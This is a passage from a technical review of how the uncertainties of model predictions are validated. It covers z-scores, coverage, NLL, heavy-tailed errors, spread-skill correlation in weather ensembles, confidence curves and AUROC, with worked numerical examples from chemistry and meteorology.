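Bich replied to this last objection that when a phenomenon has a spread of values, the guide already allows metrologists to treat the quantities that describe the spread as the measurands. Each of those quantities can have a single value. For example, one could measure the bar's average length over a summer. Mari and colleagues disagree with this approach because they want metrologists to fit their mathematical tools to the things people measure, rather than redefine those things to suit the tools.

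The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Mari and colleagues agree that "parameter" has become too narrow, and propose "mathematical entity" in its place. The remark about lists of doubts is not very strong, since an uncertainty budget would still contain standard deviations under the new definition. But if nothing would change in the laboratory, as Bich assures readers, there is also less reason to give up a definition that has served for thirty years. A test of calibration would be the same under either definition, because it can only test the number that expresses a doubt.

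The webinar did not settle the matter. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* reports an audience of more than 2,000 across three platforms, while JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of the committee's January meeting, gives a figure of just over 900. About 450 people answered two poll questions. Two thirds favoured the new definition, but half said they needed more justification before forming an opinion, so some people must have said both. Several members of the vocabulary group also felt the webinar had not presented all sides evenly.

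Work on further explanation went slowly, and the vocabulary group returned to the old definition for its draft of the fourth edition. On 23 January 2026 JCGM decided to send this draft to its member organisations, which would have six months to vote on publishing it. Only editorial comments could still change the text, and substantive objections would wait for a later edition. If the draft were accepted, JCGM would describe uncertainty as "doubt" in its introduction to the guide but define it as a parameter in its vocabulary.

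### When the reference value is uncertain

Under either definition, someone who tests uncertainties must also allow for those of the reference values. The law of propagation shows how. The error E = R − V is a difference between two quantities, so its coefficients are +1 for the reference value R and −1 for the prediction V. Squaring removes the minus sign. If the errors of R and V are independent,

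u_E² = u_R² + u_V²

Pernot uses this combined uncertainty for predicted molecular energies, and one should divide E by it to get the z-score.

Leaving out u_R makes a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model's predictions have a perfectly calibrated standard uncertainty of u_V = 1, and the reference values have u_R = 0.75. The differences between predictions and reference values then have a variance of 1² + 0.75² = 1.56. Dividing these differences by u_V alone gives a mean squared z-score of about 1.56, when a calibrated model should have 1. A tester might then multiply all the model's uncertainties by √1.56 = 1.25, even though the excess comes from uncertainty in the reference values.

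One can ignore a reference's uncertainty, as the inspector of the scale does, when u_R is small enough relative to u_V. If u_R is a tenth of u_V, ignoring it raises the mean squared z-score by only 1%, which is hard to detect in a test set of ordinary size. The increase is 11% if u_R is a third of u_V, and 100% if the two are equal.

Overstating u_R has the opposite effect and can hide real overconfidence. This can easily happen when a tester overlooks a coverage factor. If a certificate gives an expanded uncertainty of 1.5 with k = 2, the standard uncertainty is 0.75. A tester who enters 1.5 instead will expect a variance of 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. The calibrated model's mean squared z-score will then be 1.56/3.25 = 0.48, which makes its uncertainties look much too large.

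The formula also depends on independence, and predictions and references are not always independent. A model may have learned from data that came from the same instrument as the reference values, and then both contain some of the same error, like the ten resistors. JCGM's rule for correlated inputs becomes, for a difference,

u_E² = u_R² + u_V² − 2r·u_R·u_V

where r is the correlation between the errors of R and V. With r = 0.5 and the same uncertainties as before, the variance of E falls from 1.56 to 0.81. The prediction now typically lies closer to the reference value than to the truth. A tester who assumes independence will find a mean squared z-score of 0.81/1.56 = 0.52 for a calibrated model, and may pass a model whose uncertainties are really too small. More test cases from the same instrument will not correct this, because they all contain the shared error.

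## Testing whether uncertainties have the right size on average

Once the uncertainty for each error in a test set includes the uncertainty of the reference value, we can test whether the errors are about as large overall as the uncertainties imply. Passing this test establishes only average calibration, which is a weak requirement, but if the uncertainties fail it, finer tests have little point. Pernot developed most of the procedure below on computational chemistry data, but it requires only a list of errors and their uncertainties.

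### Checking for bias

The first step is to average the errors. If the predictions are unbiased, the mean error should be small compared with its standard error, s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the errors and M is the number of cases. In the table of eight cases, the mean error is −0.21 and its standard error is 0.84, so the predictions show no sign of bias.

If the mean error is clearly different from zero, one should correct the predictions and recalculate the errors before testing the uncertainties. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022) bases this step on the ISO guide, which assumes that results have already been corrected for all known significant systematic effects. The later tests then apply only to the corrected predictions.

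Skipping this step can hide a fault. For the thermometer that always reads one degree low, the mean squared z-score is a perfect 1, although the variance of the z-scores is 0. The two quantities are related by

variance of Z = mean(Z²) − (mean Z)²

so they agree only when the z-scores average about zero. Pernot's earlier papers test the variance and the later ones mostly test the mean square.

### Comparing errors with uncertainties

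The simplest test compares the mean squared error with the mean squared uncertainty, which machine-learning papers often call the mean variance. In the running example these are 4.94 and 5, which agree very well. The mean squared z-score is 0.99, against a target of 1.

Exchanging u = 1 and u = 3 between the two halves of the table, as before, leaves the mean squared error at 4.94 and the mean squared uncertainty at 5. But the mean squared z-score rises to 4.49, because each error is divided by its own uncertainty before squaring. Case 6, with a z-score of −4.5, contributes 20.25 to the sum of 35.9.

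Pernot ran the same experiment on a larger scale with 5,000 simulated predictions. In the original set, Case A, each error came from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was the stated uncertainty. Case C kept the same errors but randomly shuffled the uncertainties. The ratio of the variance of the errors to the mean squared uncertainty was 0.98 in both cases, but the variance of the z-scores rose from 1.02 in Case A to 53.8 in Case C. The ratio alone would not have shown that the uncertainties in Case C were unrelated to the errors they were paired with.

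The z-score test is much older than machine learning. In 1932 the physicist Raymond Birge introduced a ratio for checking whether the residuals of a least-squares fit, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, are as large as the measurement uncertainties imply:

R² = (1/ν) × sum of (E/u)²

Here R² is the square of the Birge ratio, and ν is the number of cases, M, minus the number of parameters adjusted in the fit. For predictions tested on new data, no parameters were adjusted to those data, so ν = M and R² is the mean squared z-score. If a model is tested on the data used to fit it, ν is less than M. For example, a straight line has two parameters, so if it is fitted to ten points and tested on them, the expected mean squared z-score is 0.8 rather than 1, even when the uncertainties are right.

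### Counting coverage

If the uncertainties are given as intervals, one compares their coverage with the stated probability. Coverage above that probability is also a failure, since anyone can raise coverage by widening every interval.

A standard uncertainty u must first be converted to an interval. For normally distributed errors, the 95% interval extends 1.96u either side of the prediction. In the running example, all eight cases fall inside their 95% intervals, but only five do after the exchange.

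When nearly all cases fall inside their predicted intervals, counting them doesn't show how far the intervals are from the right width. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) re-examines two models by Proppe and Kircher that gave 95% intervals for the logarithms of reaction rates. Both models' intervals covered 99.5% of cases, but they were at most about twice as wide as they should have been for one model and up to eight times as wide for the other. Pernot therefore recommends also comparing the average width of the intervals with the width of the range that holds 95% of the errors.

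### Putting a confidence interval on each result

Whether a mean squared z-score of 0.9 indicates a problem depends on how far chance could have moved it from 1. The standard test for normal errors is a chi-squared test, but Pernot found that it is unreliable when the errors are not normally distributed, as is often the case in chemistry.

The usual alternative is the bootstrap. From a test set of M cases, one draws M cases at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each error stays paired with its uncertainty. One calculates the statistic for this set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. If the range includes the target, the uncertainties pass. Pernot uses a version called BCa, which corrects the range for bias and skewness.

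For coverage, a formula for proportions works better than the bootstrap. When all eight cases lie inside their intervals, every resample also has 100% coverage, so the bootstrap range has zero width. The Wilson method with a continuity correction, which Pernot prefers, gives a range from about 60% to 100%.

These ranges show that a small test set can establish little. For the original eight cases, the bootstrap range of the mean squared z-score runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.5, so the uncertainties could be noticeably too large or too small. Even for the exchanged uncertainties, with a mean squared z-score of 4.49, the range can include 1. About 4% of the possible resamples have a value below 1 because they omit the worst cases, and a simple 95% range cuts off only 2.5% at each end. The coverage count rejects the exchanged uncertainties, since the range for five out of eight ends at about 90%,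 but that test relies on the assumption of normal errors.

How many cases are enough? Pernot calculated the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given fault in coverage:

| Stated probability | Actual coverage | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 150 |
| 95% | 90% | about 200 |
| 95% | 94% or 96% | more than 2,000 |
| 50% | 45% | about 800 |

Tests of z-scores need a similar number of cases, but many published test sets are smaller. Bakowies and von Lilienfeld checked their 95% intervals for molecular vibrational energies on 99 cases. Pernot obtained a coverage of 92% with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points, which is compatible with 95% but also with 90%.

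### What negative log-likelihood adds

Many machine-learning papers report the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It measures how improbable the observed values were according to the model's own distributions, so a lower value is better. If those distributions are normal,

NLL = ½ [mean(Z²) + mean(ln u²) + ln 2π]

The first term of the NLL grows when the uncertainties are too small for the errors, and the second grows with the uncertainties, so a model cannot improve its score by predicting enormous uncertainties. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) also notes that, on average, only a model whose distributions match the true ones achieves the lowest possible NLL.

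The table below adds a third set of uncertainties, which gives every case the same u of 2.24.

| Statistic | Original | Groups exchanged | Constant u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error ÷ mean squared uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean squared z-score | 0.99 | 4.49 | 0.99 |
| Cases within 1.96u | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| NLL | 1.96 | 3.71 | 2.22 |

Only the NLL distinguishes the original uncertainties from the constant ones. The original set scores better because it is sharper, with small uncertainties where the errors are small.

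But the NLL also depends on accuracy, so it is a poor test of calibration. Suppose one model has typical errors of 1 and predicts u = 1, and another has typical errors of 0.1 and predicts u = 0.05. The first has an NLL of 1.42. The second is overconfident by a factor of two, yet its NLL is −0.08. That may be the right ranking for someone choosing between the models, but the lower score doesn't mean the second model's uncertainties are better. *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization* (2021) gives an example of two distributions with different widths σ₁ and σ₂, each scored on data drawn from itself. Both are exactly right, but their NLLs differ by ln(σ₂/σ₁).

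The NLL can serve as a test if we know the value it should have. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) calculates this reference value by setting mean(Z²) to 1 in the formula. It is 1.97 for the original set and 2.22 for the constant one, so both pass. For a given set of uncertainties, though, the other two terms are fixed, so the test only checks whether mean(Z²) is 1. It has no advantage over the z-score test and also assumes that the errors are normal.

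### When a few large values dominate

A few very large values can distort all the tests based on squares. If 1,000 cases have a mean squared z-score of 1, changing one ordinary case to a z-score of 30 raises the mean to about 1.9. Heavy-tailed distributions, which produce such values more often than a normal distribution does, are common. Excess kurtosis measures tail weight and equals 0 for a normal distribution. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025) reports values of 34, 35 and 176 for its errors in predicting three properties of machined surfaces.

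*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (Pernot, 2024) examines how much heavy tails affect the tests. The comparison of mean squares and the z-score test disagreed on five of nine published data sets of physical and chemical properties. They agreed on only 14 of 33 further data sets, which Jacobs and colleagues had published with recalibrated uncertainties.

Large uncertainties explain much of the disagreement between the two tests. A handful of them can dominate the mean squared uncertainty, but they usually produce small z-scores because the uncertainty is in the denominator. For the 13,885 atomization energies discussed earlier, for example, the root mean squared error was 26% larger than the root mean squared uncertainty, and the data set narrowly failed that comparison. It passed the z-score test, with a mean squared z-score of 0.97 and a range from 0.94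 to 1.01. When Pernot removed the 5% of cases with the largest uncertainties, the two tests agreed much better.

Simulations support the preference for z-scores. Pernot generated sets of 5,000 cases with perfectly calibrated uncertainties, so about 95% of the sets should pass a 95% test. When only the uncertainties had heavy tails, about 95% of the sets passed the z-score test throughout, but fewer than 80% passed the comparison of mean squares in the worst case. When the z-scores had heavy tails, both tests rejected too many calibrated sets, and only about 65% passed in the most extreme simulation. The bootstrap can only reuse errors that occurred, so if a test set lacks rare large errors, the range is too narrow.

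Outliers can also cause the opposite mistake, a pass that nobody should accept. One of the 33 data sets, on the elastic properties of materials, had a mean squared z-score of about 820 because of five extreme errors. It still passed, because the bootstrap range was so wide that it included 1. One therefore has to look at the statistic and its range as well as the test's outcome. Pernot suggests first measuring the skewness of the squared z-scores, using the gap between their mean and median, and not relying on the z-score test when the skewness is too high.

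Coverage is less sensitive to extreme errors, because an error far outside its interval counts as one miss whether it is 3 or 300 times u. In 2022 Pernot advised against turning standard uncertainties into intervals, since the shape of the error distribution is usually unknown. *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) partly reverses this advice. The z-scores of most of the 33 data sets closely followed Student's t-distributions, a family of bell-shaped curves whose tails range from nearly normal to very heavy. Unless the tails are extremely heavy, the share of errors inside ±1.96u stays within half a percentage point of 95%. By coverage, 18 data sets passed, five failed and ten were untestable, compared with 16 untestable by the z-score test.

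The rule works only near 95%. For a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has quite heavy tails, the coverage of correct uncertainties compares with the normal values as follows:

| Interval | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| ±1u | 68% | 77% |
| ±1.96u | 95% | 95% |
| ±3u | 99.7% | 98.7% |

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) compares coverage at one, two and three standard deviations with those of a normal distribution, as is common practice. If the errors are heavy-tailed, good standard deviations would look too large when judged by coverage at one standard deviation and too small when judged at three. Jacobs and colleagues' data show the first effect, with coverage at one standard deviation too high in all 33 sets.

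Researchers disagree about how the z-scores of a calibrated model should be distributed. According to *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026), they should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Pernot objects to the same assumption in the work of Jacobs and colleagues, because a standard deviation doesn't specify a distribution's shape, and very few of the 33 data sets would count as calibrated if normality were required. Pernot is right about uncertainties stated as standard deviations. But it is fair to test the shape when a model outputs full normal distributions, because the shape is then part of the prediction.

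Coverage is robust because it treats an enormous error like any other miss. This makes it the wrong test to rely on if a user most fears rare, enormous errors. Looking at the ten largest z-scores as well takes little effort.

### When errors in the uncertainties cancel

Even in the z-score test, uncertainties that are too large can offset others that are too small. Pernot's simulated Case B had the same errors as Case A, but each uncertainty was the overall average with about 10% random variation. The ratio of variances was 0.97 and the variance of the z-scores was 1.02, so the set passed both tests even though the differences between its uncertainties were entirely random.

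Pandey and Jacobsen calculated 257 heats of formation, the energy changes when compounds form from their elements, along with their uncertainties. The variance of the z-scores was 1.28, with a standard uncertainty of 0.20, which is compatible with 1. But among cases with similar stated uncertainties, the variance ranged from 0.5 to 3. A larger test set would not reveal these differences, because the average is about right, so groups of cases have to be tested separately.

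This also limits what one can conclude when statistics agree or disagree. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures of uncertainty quality on 26 data sets and found they often ranked the same results differently. They warn that authors could pick whichever measure makes a method look successful. It is safer to choose the test before seeing the results, based on how people will use the uncertainties.

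### When the uncertainty comes from a few repeats

Many programs estimate uncertainty by predicting the same quantity several times, for example with several neural networks trained from different random starting points. The final prediction is the mean of the n values, and a Type A evaluation gives the standard uncertainty of that mean as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the values.

With few repeats, s is itself a rough estimate. Sometimes the n values happen to lie close together, which makes s far too small and the z-score very large. Values that happen to be widely spread make the z-score too small, but this does not compensate, because a squared z-score can't fall below 0 and has no upper limit. If the values are normally distributed around the true value, the z-scores follow a Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and their expected variance is

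(n − 1) / (n − 3)

This is 4/2 = 2 for five repeats, 1.4 for eight and 1.07 for thirty, and it has no finite value for three or fewer. A tester who expects 1 from an ensemble of five will conclude that the model is overconfident even when its uncertainties are as good as five values allow. The comparison of mean squares does not need this correction, because s² is the right size on average.

The formula assumes normally distributed values. In simulations with other distributions, Pernot found that a variance between about 1.7 and 2.4 is acceptable for five repeats, and that the shape of the distribution matters little with about ten or more repeats.

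The correction is far too small to explain the z-score variance of some published uncertainties. Lin and colleagues calculated how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins, repeating each calculation five times. For 333 such results, Pernot found a z-score variance of 120 instead of the expected 2. Allowing for an uncertainty of 0.4 kilocalories per mole in the experimental reference values reduced it to 6.1. That is still too high, especially since adding a fixed amount to every uncertainty makes the uncertainties less erratic, which should bring the expected value below 2. The likely cause is error in the physical model. All five repeats use the same model, so they can agree closely and still be wrong by the same amount.

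## Testing whether larger uncertainties go with larger errors

Uncertainties can have the right size on average and still be assigned to the wrong predictions, as in Pernot's shuffled data set. Anyone who uses uncertainties to decide which predictions to distrust needs to know whether larger uncertainties tend to go with larger errors. Many papers test this with a correlation coefficient, which is usually far below 1 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

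### Correlating uncertainties with errors

The test calculates the correlation between the stated uncertainty u and the absolute error |E| across all predictions. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the pairs of values follow a rising straight line. It is 1 when they fit such a line perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relation. The Spearman coefficient applies the same calculation to the ranks of the values, so only their order matters.

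In the table of eight cases, the mean absolute error is 0.93 where u = 1 and 2.75 where u = 3. The Pearson correlation is 0.73 and the Spearman correlation is 0.82. Swapping the uncertainties between the two halves changes the Pearson correlation to −0.73, so this test detects a fault that the comparison of mean squares missed.

But the test does not check the scale of the uncertainties. Multiplying every uncertainty in the table by ten leaves the Pearson correlation at 0.73, although the mean squared z-score drops from 0.99 to about 0.01. Adding the same amount to every uncertainty also leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. The Spearman coefficient stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the uncertainties, such as squaring each u.

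Correlation doesn't depend on scale, which makes it useful when a measure of uncertainty isn't in the same units as the error. *CRISP* (Judge, Bernard and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test programs that outline organs in medical images. The paper correlates each image's uncertainty, summed over pixels and taken relative to the size of the organ, with the Dice score, which measures how well the program's outline overlaps an expert's.

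Most published correlations between uncertainty and error are middling, and researchers interpret them differently. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives three examples from chemistry. Tynes and colleagues obtained Spearman correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and considered their uncertainties a useful proxy for error. Greenman and colleagues obtained 0.52 and warned against treating the order of uncertainties as a good guide to the order of errors. Hirschfeld and colleagues tried many methods on one data set, obtained 0.34 at best, and concluded that none did particularly well. Judging between these interpretations requires knowing what correlation a model with correct uncertainties would have obtained.

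### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores below 1

Suppose each error is E = uZ, where u is the predicted uncertainty and Z is drawn independently of u from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The uncertainties are then calibrated at every level. The mean of |Z| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so cases with the same u have an average absolute error of about 0.80u, and these averages lie exactly on a straight line. Individual absolute errors scatter around that line with a standard deviation of about 0.60u. This scatter keeps the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error below 1, and better uncertainties can't remove it because these are already correct.

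The size of the effect follows from two quantities:

covariance of u and |E| = √(2/π) × variance of u

variance of |E| = mean(u²) − (2/π)(mean u)²

The squared Pearson correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. With g = (mean u)² / mean(u²), it simplifies to

ρ² = (2/π)(1 − g) / (1 − (2/π)g)

The ratio g is 1 when all the uncertainties are equal and approaches 0 as they vary more. The expected score of a calibrated model with normal errors therefore depends only on how much its uncertainties vary relative to their mean.

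A common assumption is that u is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. If that logarithm has standard deviation b, called the log-spread here, then g = exp(−b²) and

ρ² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π)exp(−b²))

| Log-spread b | Range that holds about two thirds of the uncertainties | Pearson correlation of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | within a factor of 1.2 of the median | 0.25 |
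| 0.5 | within a factor of 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 1 | within a factor of 2.7 | 0.72 |
| no limit | | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.25 can therefore come from perfectly calibrated uncertainties that are similar to each other. In the running example, g is 4/5, so a calibrated model with those uncertainties should have a correlation of about 0.51. The observed 0.73 is higher, but eight cases are too few for the difference to mean much.

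The ceiling of 0.80 is the mean of |Z| for a normal distribution, and it changes with the shape of the error distribution. It is 0.87 if the errors are spread evenly over a range and 0.71 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. It would be 1 only if every error were exactly +u or −u.

The Spearman coefficient has no such ceiling. It approaches 1 when some uncertainties are thousands of times larger than others, because the uncertainties then almost completely determine the order of the errors. Real uncertainties seldom vary that much. Rasmussen and colleagues consider it typical in chemistry for the highest uncertainties to be about three times the lowest. When they simulated normal errors with correct uncertainties between 0.5 and 1.5, the Spearman correlation was only 0.31.

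### The spread-skill relation in weather forecasting

In the 1990s, meteorologists tested whether larger uncertainties went with larger errors in weather forecasts. Forecasting centres often run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The ensemble's spread, usually the standard deviation of its members, is the stated uncertainty of their mean. Forecasters hoped that a small spread would show which days' forecasts they could trust, and they tested this by correlating the spread with the error, a measure they call the spread-skill correlation. The results were disappointing. According to the entry *Spread skill correlation* in the Glossary of Meteorology, the correlation may be low even for a perfect model, because the spread estimates the expected error and not the error on a particular day.

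In 1993 Houtekamer calculated expected local errors for three-day forecasts over 24 consecutive days and fitted their variability with a two-parameter statistical model. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting mesoscale uncertainty*, restate this model, in which the spread is log-normal and the errors are normal, and trace the limit of √(2/π) to it. They report that the log-spread of real ensembles is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. By the formula above, a perfect ensemble would then have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. They found that published correlations generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7.

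Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, examined operational forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). The correlation between spread and skill should be larger where the spread varies more from day to day, and they found that geographical differences in the relation between the two followed differences in this variability. They also argued that the spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small. On a day with an ordinary spread, the forecaster learns little beyond the usual size of the errors.

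Two winters of forecasts were too few to explain why the spread varied more in some places. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* therefore uses a simplified atmospheric model, run over 21 years of observed weather. The spread of the model's three-day forecasts varied most over the eastern Pacific and the eastern Atlantic, where slow changes in the jet streams affect how fast small errors grow.

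Grimit and Mass also simulated how much a perfect ensemble can help predict forecast errors. They generated 10,000 artificial forecasts, each with 50 members, and drew each outcome from the same distribution as the members. With a log-spread of 0.5, using each day's ensemble to predict the distribution of its error improved a standard score by 6% over always using the long-run distribution of errors. Grouping past errors by the ensemble's variance improved the score by 3%. The gains came mainly from days with extreme spread. Even correct uncertainties can therefore be weak predictors of individual errors.

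A low correlation can mean either that the uncertainties are poor or that they vary little. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, separate these explanations by calculating what a perfect ensemble would have scored. They pick one member at random, treat it as the observed weather and correlate the spread with the resulting errors. For forecasts of rainfall over the Brahmaputra basin, one to ten days ahead, the real correlations were between 0.33 and 0.41, while the perfect-ensemble values were between 0.49 and 0.68. They then rescale the result as

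score = (r_forecast − r_reference) / (r_perfect − r_reference)

where r_reference is the correlation of a forecast with no useful spread. If that is zero, the forecasts reached between about half and three quarters of the possible correlation. A cheap statistical model, in which the uncertainty depended only on the amount of rain predicted, scored better than the ensemble.

A high rescaled score does not guarantee that the spread is useful. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) therefore tests separately whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble and whether its variation follows the expected error. In forecasts of temperatures in the western United States and flow in the Brahmaputra, statistical correction could make the relation between spread and error as good as a perfect ensemble's, but some of the potential information in the varying spread was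 lost.

Meteorologists also use "spread-error relationship" for a different test, which compares mean squared error with mean ensemble variance. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, prove that an unreliable ensemble can pass this test even without bias. Its members may vary more over a season than the real weather does, while a mismatch between how closely they follow each other and how closely they follow the truth cancels the effect on the comparison. Forecasting centres often tune their ensembles by this comparison alone, and Dirkson and Buehner show that this can make forecasts worse. They suggest comparing the correlation between two members with that between a member and the truth, and checking the long-run mean and variance separately.

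### Dropping the most uncertain cases

A confidence curve shows how the error changes as the most uncertain predictions are discarded. To plot it, one calculates the error over the whole test set, removes the most uncertain 1% of cases, recalculates the error for the rest, and repeats this until few cases remain. Researchers in computer vision call this a sparsification curve. If large errors go with large uncertainties, the curve falls steadily. A flat curve means that discarding uncertain cases doesn't help, and a rising one means that the discarded predictions were more accurate than those kept.

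The model's curve is usually compared with the "oracle", the curve obtained by removing the cases with the largest actual errors first. No ranking by predicted uncertainty can do better than the oracle. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between the two curves after both are divided by the error of the full test set. An AUSE of 0 means that the uncertainties rank the cases in the same order as their errors.

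Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, argues that the oracle is the wrong reference for uncertainties stated as standard deviations. To follow the oracle exactly, the uncertainties would have to predict the size of each error, as if every error were exactly +u or −u. The oracle also depends only on the errors, so the distance to it cannot show whether the uncertainties have the right scale.

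*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* recommends AUSE for some purposes, but one of its experiments supports this objection. The outcome was equally likely to lie on either of two curves, one above and one below a central line. An ensemble of neural networks that could describe only a single peak predicted the central line, so its errors almost always equalled the distance from that line to either curve. Its wide predicted distribution reflected that distance. Because its predicted uncertainty closely matched the size of its errors, the ensemble achieved a nearly perfect AUSE of 0.007, while the distribution that had generated the data scored 0.52, where lower is better.

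Pernot proposes a probabilistic reference in place of the oracle. It keeps the model's predicted uncertainties but replaces each error with a random draw from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation u. The confidence curve for these simulated errors shows what to expect if the uncertainties are right. Repeating the draw several hundred times gives an average curve, which serves as the reference, and a band that contains 95% of the simulated curves. The model's own curve should stay inside this band.

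The running example shows how the yardsticks differ. Cases with equal uncertainties could be removed in any order, so the figures average the squared errors over all possible orders.

| Cases removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error of the rest | 2.22 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 2.22 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Probabilistic reference | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
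| Probabilistic reference, every u ten times larger | 22.4 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The model's curve follows the probabilistic reference closely. It differs from the oracle after two and after six removals because u does not distinguish between cases within each half of the table. When every uncertainty is ten times larger, the first two rows stay the same but the reference moves far from them, so comparing the curve with the reference reveals the wrong scale.

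Pernot recommends using the root mean squared error for this test. The average squared value of the artificial errors is u² whatever the shape of their distribution, so the reference is roughly the root mean square of the remaining uncertainties. With the mean absolute error, the reference would depend on the assumed shape. A heavy-tailed distribution still widens the band, which matters when a curve lies close to the band's edge. The common practice of dividing each curve by its starting value should also be avoided, because it removes the information about scale.

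Pernot tried the method on Palmer and colleagues' 2,040 predictions of how atoms diffuse through materials. For one model, the original uncertainties were about √2 times too large. The summed distance between the model's curve and the reference was 9.5, whereas correct uncertainties would give a distance below 1.1 in 95% of simulations. Palmer and colleagues' recalibration reduced the distance to 1.5, but this was still above the new limit of 0.91, mainly because of errors in the smaller uncertainties. Dividing the original uncertainties by √2 instead gave a distance of 0.77, within the limit of 0.83. The recalibrated curve was no closer to the oracle than the original, so a test based on the oracle would not have shown the improvement.

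Confidence curves can also reveal oddities that are hidden when tests average over groups of cases. In another of Palmer and colleagues' data sets, on the minerals called perovskites, the curve dropped abruptly to zero near its end. A cluster of predictions had stated uncertainties around 0.01 but errors smaller than 0.00000001. An earlier check that divided the data into 15 groups had not revealed this cluster.

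A curve that weaves in and out of the band, however, is hard to interpret. It shows a problem at some levels of uncertainty but not whether the uncertainties are calibrated on average, so Pernot advises checking the z-scores as well.

### Ranking right and wrong answers

For answers that can only be right or wrong, the AUROC replaces the correlation. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half.

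Calibrated confidences again fall short of a perfect score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with a confidence of 90% and 50 with 60%, and both groups are calibrated. It is then right 45 times in the first group and 30 times in the second, which leaves 5 and 20 wrong answers. Among the 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in 900 and the same confidence in 825, so

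AUROC = (900 + 825/2) / 1,875 = 0.70

As with numerical predictions, the highest AUROC a calibrated model can get depends on how much its confidences vary. If they are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the AUROC is 0.72, and if they are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it is 0.83. It reaches 1 only when the model is certain whether each answer is right or wrong. Comparing AUROCs across sets of questions can therefore mislead, because a model can score higher on a set that mixes trivial and impossible questions than on a set of uniformly difficult ones.

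Some researchers also use the AUROC for numerical predictions by counting errors above a chosen limit as failures. The AUROC then depends on the limit. In the running example, it is 0.90 with a limit of 1.8 and 0.83 with a limit of 2.5.

### Comparing the measures on the same data

Rasmussen and colleagues compared the Spearman coefficient with three other measures on two chemical data sets. Models for the first data set predicted a calculated index of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and were tested on 5,000 molecules. Models for the second predicted the energy needed to remove an electron from compounds that contain a transition metal. The researchers also calculated a simulated Spearman coefficient for each set of uncertainties by drawing normally distributed errors from the stated uncertainties 1,000 times, much as Pernot does for confidence curves.

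| Task and source of the uncertainties | Observed Spearman | Expected if uncertainties were right |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility, nine random forests | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Solubility, distance in last layer, 10,000 molecules | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Solubility, distance in last layer, 150,000 molecules | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Solubility, distance in earlier layer, 10,000 molecules | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Solubility, distance in earlier layer, 150,000 molecules | 0.23 | 0.13 |
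| Electron removal, network that outputs its uncertainty | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Electron removal, distance inside a network | 0.22 | 0.27 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation of those predictions. The distance methods measure how far a molecule lies from its ten nearest training examples in a network's internal representation, then convert this distance to an uncertainty with a fitted formula.

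The random forests' uncertainties correlated only weakly with their errors, but such uncertainties can still be useful. For the forest trained on the most data, errors were nearly twice as large in the most uncertain group of molecules as in the least uncertain group. The highest correlation to expect was only about 0.2, and the measured correlation was lower because the stated uncertainties varied more than the errors justified.

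An observed correlation above the expected one is also a sign of poor calibration. In the fifth row of the table, the uncertainties covered too narrow a range. They were too large for the easy molecules and too small for the hard ones. A more flexible conversion from distance to uncertainty raised the expected coefficient from 0.13 to 0.24. The observed coefficient stayed at 0.23 because the conversion did not change the order of the molecules.

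The comparison also shows that the method with the higher correlation can have the worse uncertainties. For electron removal, the network that output its own uncertainty had nearly twice the correlation of the distance method, but its larger uncertainties were much too large. The distance method had no such systematic fault, and its correlation of 0.22 agreed with the expected value within the scatter of the simulations.

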